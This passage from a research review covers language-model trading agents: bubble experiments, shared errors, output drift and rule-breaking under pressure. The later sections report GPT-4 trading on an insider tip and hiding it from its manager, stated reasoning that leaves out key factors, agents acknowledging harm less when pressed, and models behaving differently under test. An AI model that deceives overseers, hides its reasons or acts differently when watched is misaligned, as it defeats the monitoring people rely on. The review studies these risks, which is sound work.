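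Another variation changed only the colours of the signals. Replacing the original white for good news and blue for bad with green and red made little difference. When Hansen and Lee swapped green and red, so that red meant good news, the models bought on bad signals and sold on good ones in about a quarter of decisions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. The prompt had explained what the colours meant, so the error came from associations learned in training. A rule-based program would treat the colours as arbitrary labels.

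Hansen and Lee found that instructions about personality had almost no effect on how their agents traded. They told some agents that greed and fear partly drove their decisions, and gave others the age, education and job of a typical participant. The agents' explanations did not mention these profiles. The agents in Lopez-Lira's simulated market did keep to assigned roles such as value investor or momentum trader. One plausible reason is that a trading style specifies which orders to place, whereas a model given a personality has to work out what a greedy person would do. A firm might therefore find it easier to give its agents different strategies than different temperaments.

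### Bubbles with a known value

In two papers from April 2026, the agents' own decisions set the price. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) uses a market in which the correct price is easy to work out. A share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 each period, 0.7 on average. Cash earns 5% interest, so 14 units of cash also earn 0.7. The share is therefore worth 14, and the experimenters buy back every share at that price after the 20th period. The prompt includes this value. Paying 20 makes sense only for a trader who expects to resell at a higher price before the end.

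Twenty copies of one model each started with 100 units of cash and four shares. They could not borrow or sell shares they did not own. In every period, each copy wrote plans and lessons to use in later periods, forecast the price and placed orders. An auction then set the price at the level where the most shares would change hands.

Ouyang and Sui tested 14 models and found that the gap between a share's price and its value varied widely. The typical gap was about 10.7, three-quarters of the share's value, with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, but only about 0.2 with the newer Llama 3.3 70B. It was 10.3 with GPT-4o Mini and almost zero with DeepSeek V3. Averaged across all models, the price rose above 14 early on, peaked and then fell back, as in similar experiments with people.

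Momentum helped inflate the bubbles. After the price rose, agents forecast further rises, even though the share's value never changed. Higher forecasts led them to buy, and the price tended to rise further after periods when buying interest exceeded selling interest. A downward cascade involves the same feedback, with sales instead of purchases. The agents acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do, so mistaken forecasts quickly led to orders.

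Ouyang and Sui had a language model score the agents' notes from 0 to 1 for each of 20 patterns of reasoning. When the price was above 14, the scores for following momentum and for knowingly riding a bubble were each about 0.2 higher than at other times. Some agents recognised that the share was overpriced and planned to sell it to a later buyer. The notes predicted the agents' orders, though this does not prove that the written reasons caused the orders.

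### Changing the prompt

Ouyang and Sui then added instructions to every agent's prompt, encouraging or discouraging one pattern at a time. They do not label the unit of their results, but the figures appear to be average prices. If so, the average price without any added instruction was 16.96, about 3 above the share's value.

| Instruction to every agent | Apparent average price |
|---|---|
| None | 16.96 |
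| Encourage belief in a "new era" | 22.53 |
| Encourage following momentum | 22.28 |
| Discourage following momentum | 15.44 |
| Discourage extending past trends | 14.73 |
| Encourage fear of losses | 14.09 |

Discouraging agents from extending past trends removed about three-quarters of the overpricing, and discouraging momentum removed about half. Fewer than half of the 20 instructions that discouraged a behavior had a statistically clear effect. Those aimed at herding or overconfidence, for example, barely changed the price.

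Encouraging fear of losses worked best, but it may be dangerous because agents that avoid overpriced shares for fear of losses might also sell quickly when prices fall. Ouyang and Sui's market gives little information about that risk because it has no borrowing and a guaranteed buy-back at 14. The experiment also gave the instructions to every agent at once. In a real market, each firm writes its own prompts, and a firm that expects others to chase momentum may profit by doing the same.

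### Bubbles with no buy-back

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated a 2008 experiment by Hommes and co-authors in which participants forecast prices and place no orders. Six agents each predict next period's price, and the current price follows from the average prediction:

price = (average prediction + 3) / 1.05

The price each period is the agents' average prediction plus 3, divided by 1.05, where 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects 5% interest. If everybody predicts 60, the price is 60, which is the asset's fundamental value. If everybody predicts 100, the price is 98.1, so a shared prediction can be nearly correct even when it is far from the fundamental value. Agents earn up to 1,300 points a period for accurate predictions and nothing if they miss by more than 7. They cannot predict above 1,000, a limit they are not told about.

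The experiment runs for 50 periods. Saxena and colleagues count a bubble when the price stays above 300, five times the fundamental value of 60, for at least three periods. Five of the six human groups in 2008 produced one. The researchers tested 15 language models, each in a market of its own copies. Five models formed bubbles, most of which rose close to the 1,000 limit. Three models, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, kept the price at or very near the fundamental value. The other seven formed no bubbles, but most of their agents made systematically biased predictions.

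More capable models did not always produce fewer bubbles. Saxena and colleagues argue that an agent needs some skill to spot an accelerating trend and extend it, while a more capable one calculates the fundamental value and uses it as its prediction. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B produced a bubble in every run with its reasoning mode on and in none with it off. But OpenAI's o3, one of the more capable models tested, also produced one in every run.

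Markets with different models were harder to predict. Saxena and colleagues put six models together, only two of which formed bubbles on their own, and ran the same market 50 times. About half the runs produced a bubble. In 12% of runs, prices were fairly calm for the first 25 periods and swung widely later, so an observer who stopped halfway would have judged the market stable.

How the most capable models used experience helps explain how a minority could start a bubble. Saxena and colleagues placed one Gemini 3 Flash agent or one GPT-5 Mini agent among five Qwen3-14B agents. Both models began by predicting a price of 60, found that this earned little while the others chased a rising price, and switched to following the trend. GPT-5 Mini moved cautiously and earned about 320 points a period, while Gemini 3 Flash worked out how the others formed their predictions and earned about 536. Bubbles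 took an average of 9.2 periods to peak with GPT-5 Mini in the market, 6.6 with six Qwen agents, and 6.1 with Gemini 3 Flash, where they also collapsed faster. The agent that best understood its rivals earned more and made the market less stable, much as the planning agents profited from trend followers in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulation.

### Calm in one experiment, bubbles in another

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments reward different behaviour.

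| Experiment | What determines payoffs or prices | What an agent gains from guessing others' behaviour | Result for language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anand and colleagues | How many others redeem | A lot, at middling fundamentals | Sound at the extremes, split in the middle |
| Hansen and Lee | A pricing formula and the asset's true value | Only what earlier trades reveal | Less herding than professionals |
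| Ouyang and Sui | The agents' orders, then a buy-back at 14 | A chance to sell at a higher price | Anything from no bubble to a severe one |
| Saxena and colleagues | The agents' average prediction | Almost all of their earnings | Bubbles with five of 15 models |

Hansen and Lee's traders each trade once and then receive the asset's true value, so they cannot buy in the hope of reselling, which is the motive that drives a bubble. In Saxena and colleagues' experiment, an agent that predicts 60 while the price is 500 earns nothing, so following the crowd is the profitable response. Ouyang and Sui's design lies between the two, because traders can resell but all know the final price.

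Experimental design cannot fully explain the results, since models behaved very differently within the same experiment. The gap between Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 shows that one update can turn a bubble-prone market into a stable one, and an update could presumably also do the reverse. A result for one version is therefore poor evidence about the next, and providers have already replaced many of the models in these studies.

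Saxena and colleagues suggest that earlier work found language models to be stabilising partly because it tested too few kinds of agent together. Their own results support this. Gemini 3 Flash predicted exactly 60 in every run among its own copies, but helped sharpen bubbles among trend followers. A firm that tested it only with its own copies would have missed this effect. Testing the Flash Crash selling program on past prices would have had the same limitation, but the market's reaction can also change a language-model agent's strategy.

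### Have the models read the experiment?

All these designs come from published research, so a language model's training data may include descriptions of them. Its behaviour might then reflect memory of the research instead of how it would trade in an unfamiliar market.

Saxena and colleagues tested in two ways whether the models recognised the experiment. They searched the agents' explanations for telltale words, and they showed each model the instructions and asked it to name the experiment, its main result and the height of the bubbles. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash identified both the experiment and the result. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified only the result. The other ten models showed no sign of recognition, and none of the 15 gave the correct height of the bubbles.

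Saxena and colleagues conclude that memory does not drive their main results, because no model copied the human price path. That rules out simple imitation, but a model could also remember the correct price of 60. All three models that kept the market at or near 60 were among the five that showed some recognition. They were also among the most capable, and the price is easy to calculate by dividing the dividend of 3 by the interest rate of 5%, so we cannot tell whether they remembered it or worked it out. Changing the dividend and the interest rate would help, because a model that had memorised 60 would then get the price wrong.

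Gemini 3 Flash also gained an advantage from its knowledge of the market, which it used to predict its rivals' behavior. It sometimes referred to the pricing formula, although the prompt did not contain it. Qwen3-14B showed no such knowledge.

Ouyang and Sui give three reasons to think their agents were not simply reciting what they had read. The market-wide patterns required many agents to interact, the agents responded to changed prompts in the expected direction, and models differed widely. These points make word-for-word recall unlikely, but they do not show that the agents would trade the same way in a market unlike anything in their training text. Ouyang and Sui do not claim to have settled the question.

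Anand and colleagues argue that the agents in their fund experiment disagreed more at middling fundamentals than agents retrieving a known answer would have. They also report similar results after removing the story about a fund from the prompt. But when agents received private readings of θ, some identified the problem as a "global game", its textbook name, and the group converged on the textbook solution. Their coordination may have depended on having learned the same solution in training. In a real run, with no textbook cut-off to use, the agents might disagree again.

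Goldstein's point that an algorithm cannot detect that it is in an experiment holds for a Q-learning agent, which stores what it learns in a table of numbers. But a language model can sometimes identify the experiment, its authors and its earlier results.

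## Tests of language models for shared errors, drift and unreliable explanations

In the market experiments, payoffs and other traders influenced what a language model did, so it is hard to tell how much of a result came from the model itself. In simpler tests of the model alone, researchers ask many models the same question, or ask one model the same question many times, and compare the answers. Few of the questions involve trading decisions, but the tests measure how often models make the same mistake, how much their answers vary, whether their explanations are accurate and whether they follow rules when breaking them looks profitable.

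### Different models, the same wrong answer

A firm might try to avoid trading like its competitors by using a different company's model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different models are, using answers to multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions) and one run by the company Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions). Two good models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

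Each Helm question has three wrong answers, so two models that picked among them at random would choose the same one a third of the time. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which offer ten choices, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking. Random picking is a low baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would probably converge on them too.

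Two models from the same company matched more often, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their companies and designs differed. This is a problem for trading firms, which will mostly want the most accurate models.

Ross and colleagues looked for the same pattern in trading decisions. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios with different gaps between price and value, price trends, volatility and analysts' views. Some agreement between good traders is harmless, since all of them should buy a share that is too cheap, so the researchers estimated how each model responded to the gap between price and value, removed that part of its trades and compared what was left. The leftover trades were more alike between models with higher scores on general tests of ability. Sharing a provider made no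 statistically clear difference, but the 21 pairs that seven models yield are probably too few to detect a modest effect. Averaging over many models could cut the variance of the leftover trades only by about half, which corresponds to an r of about 0.5 in the crowding formula.

Language models' errors in forecasting real events are also highly correlated. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. This comparison may exaggerate how much more alike the models are, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors without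 sharing any view about the events.

A firm could let several models vote in the hope that their mistakes cancel out. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voted on legal questions. The majority was right on 84.3% of them, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

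*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an asset-management system with 21 portfolio-building agents and warns that errors in a shared model could turn apparent diversification into "a single hidden bet". The agents call conventional optimisation programs, whose results differ regardless of the language model, so the danger lies mainly in the step where language models judge those results. The paper recommends using several models and some programs that involve no language model.

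### Many agents on one model

Firms that build on the same model will still write different prompts. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured how much this reduces shared errors. Ten agents, all running on Llama 3.1 8B, bet in a small simulated prediction market, where the price of an answer reflects how likely traders think it is to be right. The correlation between two agents' errors was 0.70. By the crowding formula, ten such agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Forty agents were still equivalent to only about 1.5, and the market was no more accurate than a single agent.

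The researchers then tried to make the agents less alike:

| Change | Correlation before | Correlation after | Ten agents are then worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give each agent a different role, such as sceptic or domain expert | 0.60 | 0.44 | 2.1 |
| Mix two families of model | 0.68 | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Raise the randomness setting from 0.3 to 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 1.7 |

Using different prompts helped almost as much as using different models, but neither helped much. At a correlation of 0.40, a group is worth at most 2.5 independent agents, however many agents there are. Raising the randomness further made the agents less alike but also less accurate.

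Begin and colleagues traced much of the similarity to a late stage of training called preference optimization, which teaches a model to give the kind of answers people prefer. The error correlation rose from 0.56 before this stage to 0.80 after it in a small model, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. The test used two-choice questions written around popular misconceptions, which probably raises all of these figures. The increases are less affected, because the versions from before and after this stage answered the same questions.

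Cowen's argument that firms will profit by being different assumes that someone acts on that incentive. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites experiments by Ballestero and co-authors in which rewarding different choices made people's choices diverge but left language models' choices as similar as before. A firm can still choose a different strategy for its agent, but it may not be able to rely on the agent to find one.

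### Shared news

Different models can also make the same mistake because they read the same thing. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, gave three recent models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, a position in a share and showed them a fake headline. All three sold all their shares. They did the same after reading the fake press release that cost Emulex $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. Investors made that mistake long before language models existed, so the result shows that the models share an old weakness.

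In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, misleading commentary more than cancelled the gain in pricing accuracy from language-model traders. In each round, every agent read eight comments claiming that the share's displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high. When language models did all the trading apart from the market maker's, the average gap between price and value rose to between five and seven times its level in a market of random traders. Every order moved the price towards fair value when the commentary was neutral, but only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders did so when it was false. The false comments also told agents to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measures how readily agents follow instructions.

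The problem can be less obvious when the false signal is in an otherwise sound document. *Fin-Bias* (2026) describes a test that replaced the rating in analysts' reports with a different, fake one. Models adopted the fake rating about 30% of the time on average, ranging from 10% to 60%.

A market with several kinds of model can still get most of its orders from one of them. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) ran simulated markets with five agents from each of three model families, Llama, Qwen and Mistral, and changed only the wording of a company's announcement. When an announcement of job cuts included an explanation rather than just the facts, the Mistral agents traded at 75% of their opportunities instead of 14%. Their share of all orders rose from 18% to 57%, and the agents as a group switched from selling to buying.

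In a second, preregistered study, Li and Bandyopadhyay added one favourable and one unfavourable opinion to the facts of six other events. The opinions shifted 21% of orders between model families on average, and 14% when they repeated the test with new wording. Which family gained often depended on the wording, so a supervisor could not tell how mixed the orders were on a given day by counting the models in use. The three models were small and the background supply of shares was large, so the experiments show who trades but not how prices move.

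Rule-based firms made shared mistakes without sharing code, as in August 2007 and the rush to buy Lyft, but people could name what the traders had in common. A fund could compare its holdings with the well-known measures that Khandani and Lo used. Agents built on foundation models share those models' ways of reading any text they receive, which are harder to list. Nobody has a catalogue of the mistakes two models share, so a firm may learn of one only when both models make it.

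### The same question, asked again

A rule-based program gives the same output whenever it receives the same input in the same state, but a language model may not, even with its randomness set to zero. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) ran five models on three regulated financial tasks, 16 times for each combination of settings and 480 times in total. At zero randomness, two small models gave consistent output every time, while the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, was consistent in only 12.5% of runs, with a confidence interval of 3.5% to 36%. Database queries stayed stable even with a little randomness, while answers that drew on retrieved documents varied in 25% to 75% of cases. An agent that reads the news before trading does work more like answering from retrieved documents.

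Small differences in how a firm builds its agent can also change its trades. *TrustTrade* (2026) compared GPT-4o mini agents that used different data sources and reasoning steps. The agents often made different decisions in identical markets, and their returns and worst losses differed substantially.

Switching providers also changes the answers. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, gave seven models from seven companies the question-and-answer sessions between managers and analysts from 1,946 earnings calls of large US companies. Using identical instructions, each model scored every call on 13 measures, such as sentiment, uncertainty and political risk. The average correlation between two models' rankings of the calls was 0.52. About a third of the variation in scores came from differences between calls that the models agreed on. Another third came from some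 models scoring consistently higher or lower than others, and the rest from models reacting differently to particular calls.

This can be reconciled with the evidence that models share errors, because the two kinds of test differ. Kim and colleagues used questions with a right answer and a few tempting wrong ones, whereas a score for corporate integrity has no obvious scale. Agreement was also much higher for sentiment (0.85), an obvious input for a trading decision, than for integrity (0.32). Using several providers may therefore add the least variety where many agents act on whether the news sounds good or bad.

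Agreement was lowest, at 0.23, on a task that seems suited to a fixed rule. Boustanifar and Mansouri told the models to count specific items, such as names, dates and sums of money, and divide the count by the length of the text. Two correct copies of an ordinary program would agree exactly. The models' stated confidence was about the same whether or not other models agreed with them, so a firm could not use it to find the unreliable scores. Newer models disagreed less, but some disagreement remained.

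Disagreement about levels can change trades even when models rank companies in the same order. In a made-up example, an agent sells a company's shares when a model scores its earnings call below −0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. A replacement model scores every call 0.15 lower. The ranking stays the same, but the agent now also sells every company that used to score between −0.2 and −0.05. Boustanifar and Mansouri found that averaging all seven models made the rankings reliable for ten of the 13 measures, but the levels for only five. A change of model should therefore affect a strategy that buys the top tenth of companies less than one that uses a fixed threshold.

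Variation also means that a firm needs to run the same test many times to judge how often an agent makes a mistake. An agent that sells when it should hold in 5% of runs will pass one test 95% of the time and 20 tests in a row 36% of the time. A firm would need 59 runs of the same case without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. If the provider then updates the model, which the firm may be unable to prevent, the firm has to start counting again, because the earlier runs tested a different model.

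Run-to-run variation has the benefit of making agents less alike. Begin and colleagues' results on randomness imply that when a firm turns down the randomness to make its agent easier to test, the agent's mistakes become more likely to match those of other agents on the same model.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Unlike a learning agent, a language-model agent can write out its reasoning before it places an order. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls written reasoning "pre-interpreted" because it already consists of sentences, while researchers who study a network's internal numbers must first work out what the numbers stand for. *Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (2026) argues that written reasoning is useful in practice because, in simulated crises, the agents' stored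 reasons serve as an audit log of why events unfolded as they did, which conventional random simulations do not offer. Barton and colleagues used their agents' explanations this way to find and remove the invented trading rules.

A log is useful evidence only if the reasons in it are the real ones. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when its steps match what led to the answer. They cannot observe what led to the answer directly, so they look for inconsistencies. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes several. A model may give and justify the same answer to two questions even though the two answers contradict each other. It may also change its answer because of a hint and then construct an argument for the new one. The paper found that models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

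Omissions are harder to detect than contradictions. *Lie to Me* (2026), reviewing earlier tests, notes that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out a key factor. For example, an agent might sell a company's shares because of a rumour but mention only weak earnings in its explanation, which would then contain no false statement.

The timing of an agent's explanation also matters. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates this with a guessing game. A user tells a model to pick a number from 1 to 10, keep it secret and reply only that it has done so, then later asks for the number. If the randomness is off until that question, every repetition reaches it in exactly the same state. The answers can still differ between repetitions, so the model had not settled on a particular number in each game and produced one only when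 the user asked.

The same caution applies when a supervisor asks an agent after a crash why it sold. The agent writes a new answer to the question, and the reason it gives may not have existed at the time of the sale. Reasoning that the agent wrote before the order is better evidence, because it was at least part of the input from which the model produced the order.

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *MemeEconomy*, measured how stated reasons change under pressure. Ten models acted as investors in a simulated market for internet memes. In each round, an agent read about a real event, wrote down its beliefs and aims, and chose a meme to post for popularity points. Some memes were harmful, such as those that contained slurs or presented a fabricated claim as fact. In one version of the market, an agent had to reach a target to stay in.

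Without that threat, GPT-5.1 mentioned some harm or risk every time it chose a harmful meme. Under the threat, it did so 43% of the time. For Gemini 3 Flash the figure fell from 100% to 46%. The models could still recognise harm. They called 81 of 92 memes harmful when judging them outside the market, but acknowledged harm for only 49 of the same 92 under pressure in the market. One of the ten models mentioned harm more often under pressure. The researchers searched for words from a fixed list, so an agent that expressed concern in other words would count as silent. A firm that searched its agents' explanations for signs of wrongdoing could miss cases for the same reason, and could miss more of them when the agents had the most to gain.

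Researchers can also try to read a model's internal state instead of its words. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) describes a test of this approach to detect collusive behaviour in an agent acting as a trader. After the researchers altered the internal state to steer the agent, the score they read from it no longer tracked what the agent did.

### Breaking rules under pressure

In an experiment published in 2023, Scheurer and co-authors prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 to play an investment manager in a simulated stock market, put it under pressure to perform and gave it an insider tip. The model traded on the tip but did not mention it when reporting the trade to its manager, although nobody had told it to lie. *Large Language Model Agent in Financial Trading* (2024), a survey, treated the result as a sign of regulatory risk and urged researchers to investigate such behaviour before firms deploy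 the agents.

Shkolnikov disputes that the experiment shows an intention to deceive. The prompt supplied the role, the objective, the tip and the pressure, and the model made the trade at different rates when the instructions went from permissive to strongly discouraging. The model also chose its words partly at random. Shkolnikov compares it to a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on a tip and another to decide whether to admit it. The machine would trade and deny it a quarter of the time without planning to deceive anyone.

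Shkolnikov proposes a stricter test that compares two false statements. Denying a trade that took place protects the gains, but confessing to one that never happened has no such benefit. A model that is merely inaccurate should make both mistakes, so one that favours the denial is responding to the benefit of misleading someone. In experiments with two families of open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, some behaviour that looked deceptive did not show this kind of preference. In other tests, changing what the recipient knew did change how strongly a model favoured a false statement. Shkolnikov accepts that deceptive behaviour can do harm whatever causes it. For a firm, the cause matters mostly for choosing a remedy, because a stronger instruction may fix a fault that came from the prompt.

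Newer models also behave worse under pressure in Sakib and colleagues' meme market. When agents had to reach a target to stay in the market, all ten models chose harmful memes more often, by 14.8 percentage points on average. For GPT-5.1, the share rose from 39% to 61%. The results for individual models are uncertain because the percentages appear to come from small samples (GPT-5.1's match 9 and 14 choices out of 23). But an increase in all ten would happen by chance only about 1 time in 500.

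Sakib and colleagues found that the elimination rule had more effect than the reward or threatening language. The agents chose more harmful memes from the first round onward, so they were not reacting to losses. The extra risk did not reliably raise returns. GPT-5.1's harmful posts led to more removals, and its return on investment fell from 351 to 55 on the paper's scale.

In a test of three models, the models mentioned harm more often when advising a client than when investing for themselves, but they also chose harmful memes more often, by 9 points on average. Many firms will use language models to advise the people who place trades, and this result suggests that their advice also needs checking.

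The meme market is better evidence of risk-taking than of rule-breaking, because the prompt warned that harmful memes might lead to removal but did not forbid them, and posting a meme is not a securities offence. The learning agents in simulated markets manipulated prices because their reward did not penalize it. The language models, by contrast, were warned explicitly, but changing the stakes was enough to weaken the warning's effect.

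*A Push Down the Mountain* comes closer to the conditions of a trading desk, because it tests how the framing of messages affects collusion by a language model in a long simulation based on a real case. It used one main model, one market and few repetitions, so it cannot show how common the behaviour is. The case is public, but the agent never mentioned the lawsuit, a court or a settlement in more than 120,000 replies, which suggests that it did not recognise the test. Other research has found that some models behave differently when they appear to be under test, so good conduct in an experiment does not guarantee good conduct in a market.

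## What is known about AI agents trading real money

The best evidence about the new agents would come from those that trade real money, such as the thousands in DX Terminal Pro. But firms rarely disclose which trades a learning agent or language model made, and trading records like those from May 2010 show which account placed an order but not how its owner chose it. The evidence therefore comes from surveys, a few small contests and price data that can be explained in more than one way.

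### How much trading the new agents do

According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 52% of financial firms are actively adopting agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal through a series of steps without a person directing each one. More than half of them (29% of all firms) are running pilots, and the other 23% have gone further. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) describes the same 52% as "experimenting".

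The figure also covers agents used for any purpose in a financial firm, so a bank whose agent answers customers' questions counts the same as a fund whose agent places orders. The most common uses of AI were process automation (79% of firms), data visualisation (75%) and software development (75%). For "trading and portfolio intelligence" the share was 40% among fintechs and 42% among traditional institutions, but this includes pilots and AI of any kind, such as a statistical model that suggests trades to a person. Multiplying the figure for agents by either of these shares would not give the share of firms with trading agents, because a firm with an agent in its legal department and an old forecasting model on its trading desk would count in both, although none of its agents trades.

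The sample also limits what the figure shows. Firms chose whether to answer, between October 2025 and January 2026, and rated their own progress. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that firms more engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond. Over a third of the firms had fewer than 50 employees, and 45% of the fintechs that disclosed their AI spending reported spending less than $10,000 a year. Agents at firms of that size are unlikely to move a large market.

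Learning agents are even harder to count. Fewer respondents reported using reinforcement learning than agentic AI, which suggests a share below 52% for reinforcement learning across all functions.

The most recent official statement about trading itself suggests that agents are little used for it. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech given in June, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, and that this could change quickly. Her source was a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, which presents practitioners' judgement, and she gave no figure for the volume that agents trade.

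For its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024, the International Monetary Fund interviewed banks, asset managers, exchanges and others. Most respondents were uncomfortable with AI that generates and executes trades without human oversight, and they rejected strategies that people could not understand. They expected a person to stay involved for another three to five years, especially in decisions about large sums.

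Limiting agents to research does not remove the risk of crowding. If a hundred fund managers each ask an agent to rank the same shares and usually follow the ranking, their orders will be correlated whenever the rankings are, even though no agent places an order. The Cambridge survey suggests that many firms rely on the same suppliers. It found that 63% of firms run internal workflows on foundation models built by other companies, and that 76% use OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. These shares total well over 100%, so many firms use more than one provider. That would make their agents somewhat less alike, but the tests of shared errors suggest that the effect would be small.

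### What the 70% figure counts

Warnings about AI in markets often cite the share of trading that algorithms already do. The IMF puts it at about 70% for US shares and more than half for US futures, and Frazier, in an article about AI-driven crashes, gives "as much as 75 percent" for some markets. These figures include all algorithmic trading, even by programs that follow fixed rules. If a fund manager decides to sell 6,000 shares and a TWAP program sells 200 of them a minute, the whole sale counts as algorithmic trading, although a person made the decision and the program does no learning. The selling program of May 2010 and Knight's order router would also count.

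The Dutch markets regulator reported in 2023 that trading firms on the Euronext exchange use machine learning, "implicitly or explicitly", in 80% to 100% of their trading algorithms. This figure and the 70% don't together establish that machine learning decides most trades, because they come from different markets and the Dutch one counts algorithms, not the volume they trade. The Dutch figure also counts any use of machine learning, so it would include a selling rule that people wrote but that relies on a machine-learning forecast of the next hour's volume. The IMF similarly notes that the explicit uses may include programs that only generate signals.

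The same IMF chapter describes a survey of the Dutch energy market, in which the more autonomous algorithms seemed to use simpler methods. Firms more often used sophisticated AI to produce a signal for an existing system, where a person might make the final decision. Both findings date from 2024 or earlier, before language-model agents became common, so they are better evidence of what makes up the 70% than of how trading works today.

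In 2024, exchange-traded funds that use AI to choose and adjust their holdings managed less than $1 billion, roughly 0.002% of the value of the US stock market. The smallest share that Kohli simulated for agents was 1% of the market, about 500 times as large. Private hedge funds do not publish comparable figures, so the total for learning agents could be much higher.

Job advertisements also show no rush to hire trading staff with AI skills. The share of US advertisements for traders, portfolio managers and similar staff that included AI terms was 4.5% in 2019, peaked at 6.6% in 2022 and fell to 4.9% in 2023.

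### A contest with real money

In autumn 2025, the research firm Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, a competition in which six language models traded real money. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* argues that fixed tests soon end up in companies' training data, so a model may score well from memory, whereas future prices cannot be memorised. Live trading also avoids the problem that some models recognised the laboratory markets they were tested in.

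Each model in the contest received $10,000 to trade on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, with minimal guidance and no human intervention. The models saw only numerical data, so the contest did not test how they respond to news. The first season lasted about two weeks and ended in early November. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports the final balances.

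| Model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max (Alibaba) | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok (xAI) | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the six models lost about 30% of their $60,000, ending with about $42,300. Asianet Newsable, citing the *South China Morning Post*, stressed that the two Chinese models made money while the four American ones lost it.

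The ranking could easily be luck. Suppose all six models were equally skilled and their results differed only by chance, with the average (−30%) and standard deviation (about 35 percentage points) seen in the contest. The best of the six would still gain about 14% on average, and would gain 22% or more about one time in three. Real differences in skill may have caused part of the spread, but one round with six traders is too little data to separate skill from luck.

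Running a contest for longer would only slowly make it easier to tell skill from luck. If a trader's true average return is 1% a week, with a standard deviation of 10%, the standard error of the measured average after n weeks is 10%/√n. That average has to be about two standard errors above zero before luck becomes an unlikely explanation, which takes about 400 weeks, or nearly eight years. Providers replace their models long before then, so a contest is unlikely to measure one version's profitability this way. Running many copies of each model at once would show how much their decisions vary, but all the copies would face the same market, so a strategy that suited those weeks would do well in every account.

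*Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* describes a platform at HKU Business School in Hong Kong on which agents built on at least ten language models traded in live foreign exchange markets. According to the school's *Testing AI in the Real World*, Qwen made the largest profit. Qwen had also won an earlier contest, but if ten models were equally good, the earlier winner would come first again one time in ten, so the repeat is mild evidence of skill at best. Trading at live prices does not guarantee that real money was at stake, because agents can do so on practice accounts.

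These results are even weaker evidence about market stability, because final balances don't show how similar the agents' trades were. Four of the six agents lost between 42% and 59%, which could mean that they held similar positions or that they made different mistakes in a difficult two weeks. Distinguishing these explanations would require the timing and direction of each order, which Barton and colleagues had for DX Terminal Pro.

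The sums were also small, and in a large market a $10,000 account can trade with almost no effect on the price. All six models might have sold at once without causing the further selling that a cascade needs. A contest like this tests whether an agent can trade at prices others set, but a risk to stability arises when agents trade enough to change those prices.

### What research on trading systems measures

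Most published results come from replays of past prices or from simulations, which leave out market impact, the effect of an agent's own trades on prices. Xia and colleagues first published their survey of language-model trading in May 2026 and have since extended it to cover work that appeared up to the end of September. It includes 185 studies, of which 80 describe systems that produce trades and test them in a replay, a simulation, a benchmark or live trading. The survey lists market impact as an open problem, along with delay, chains of invented facts and strategies that stop working.

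The survey also counted how many of the 80 studies reported basic precautions:

| Precaution | Studies out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Keep test data later in time than training data | 50 |
| Include the cost of trading | 47 |
| Allow for companies that failed or left the market | 48 |
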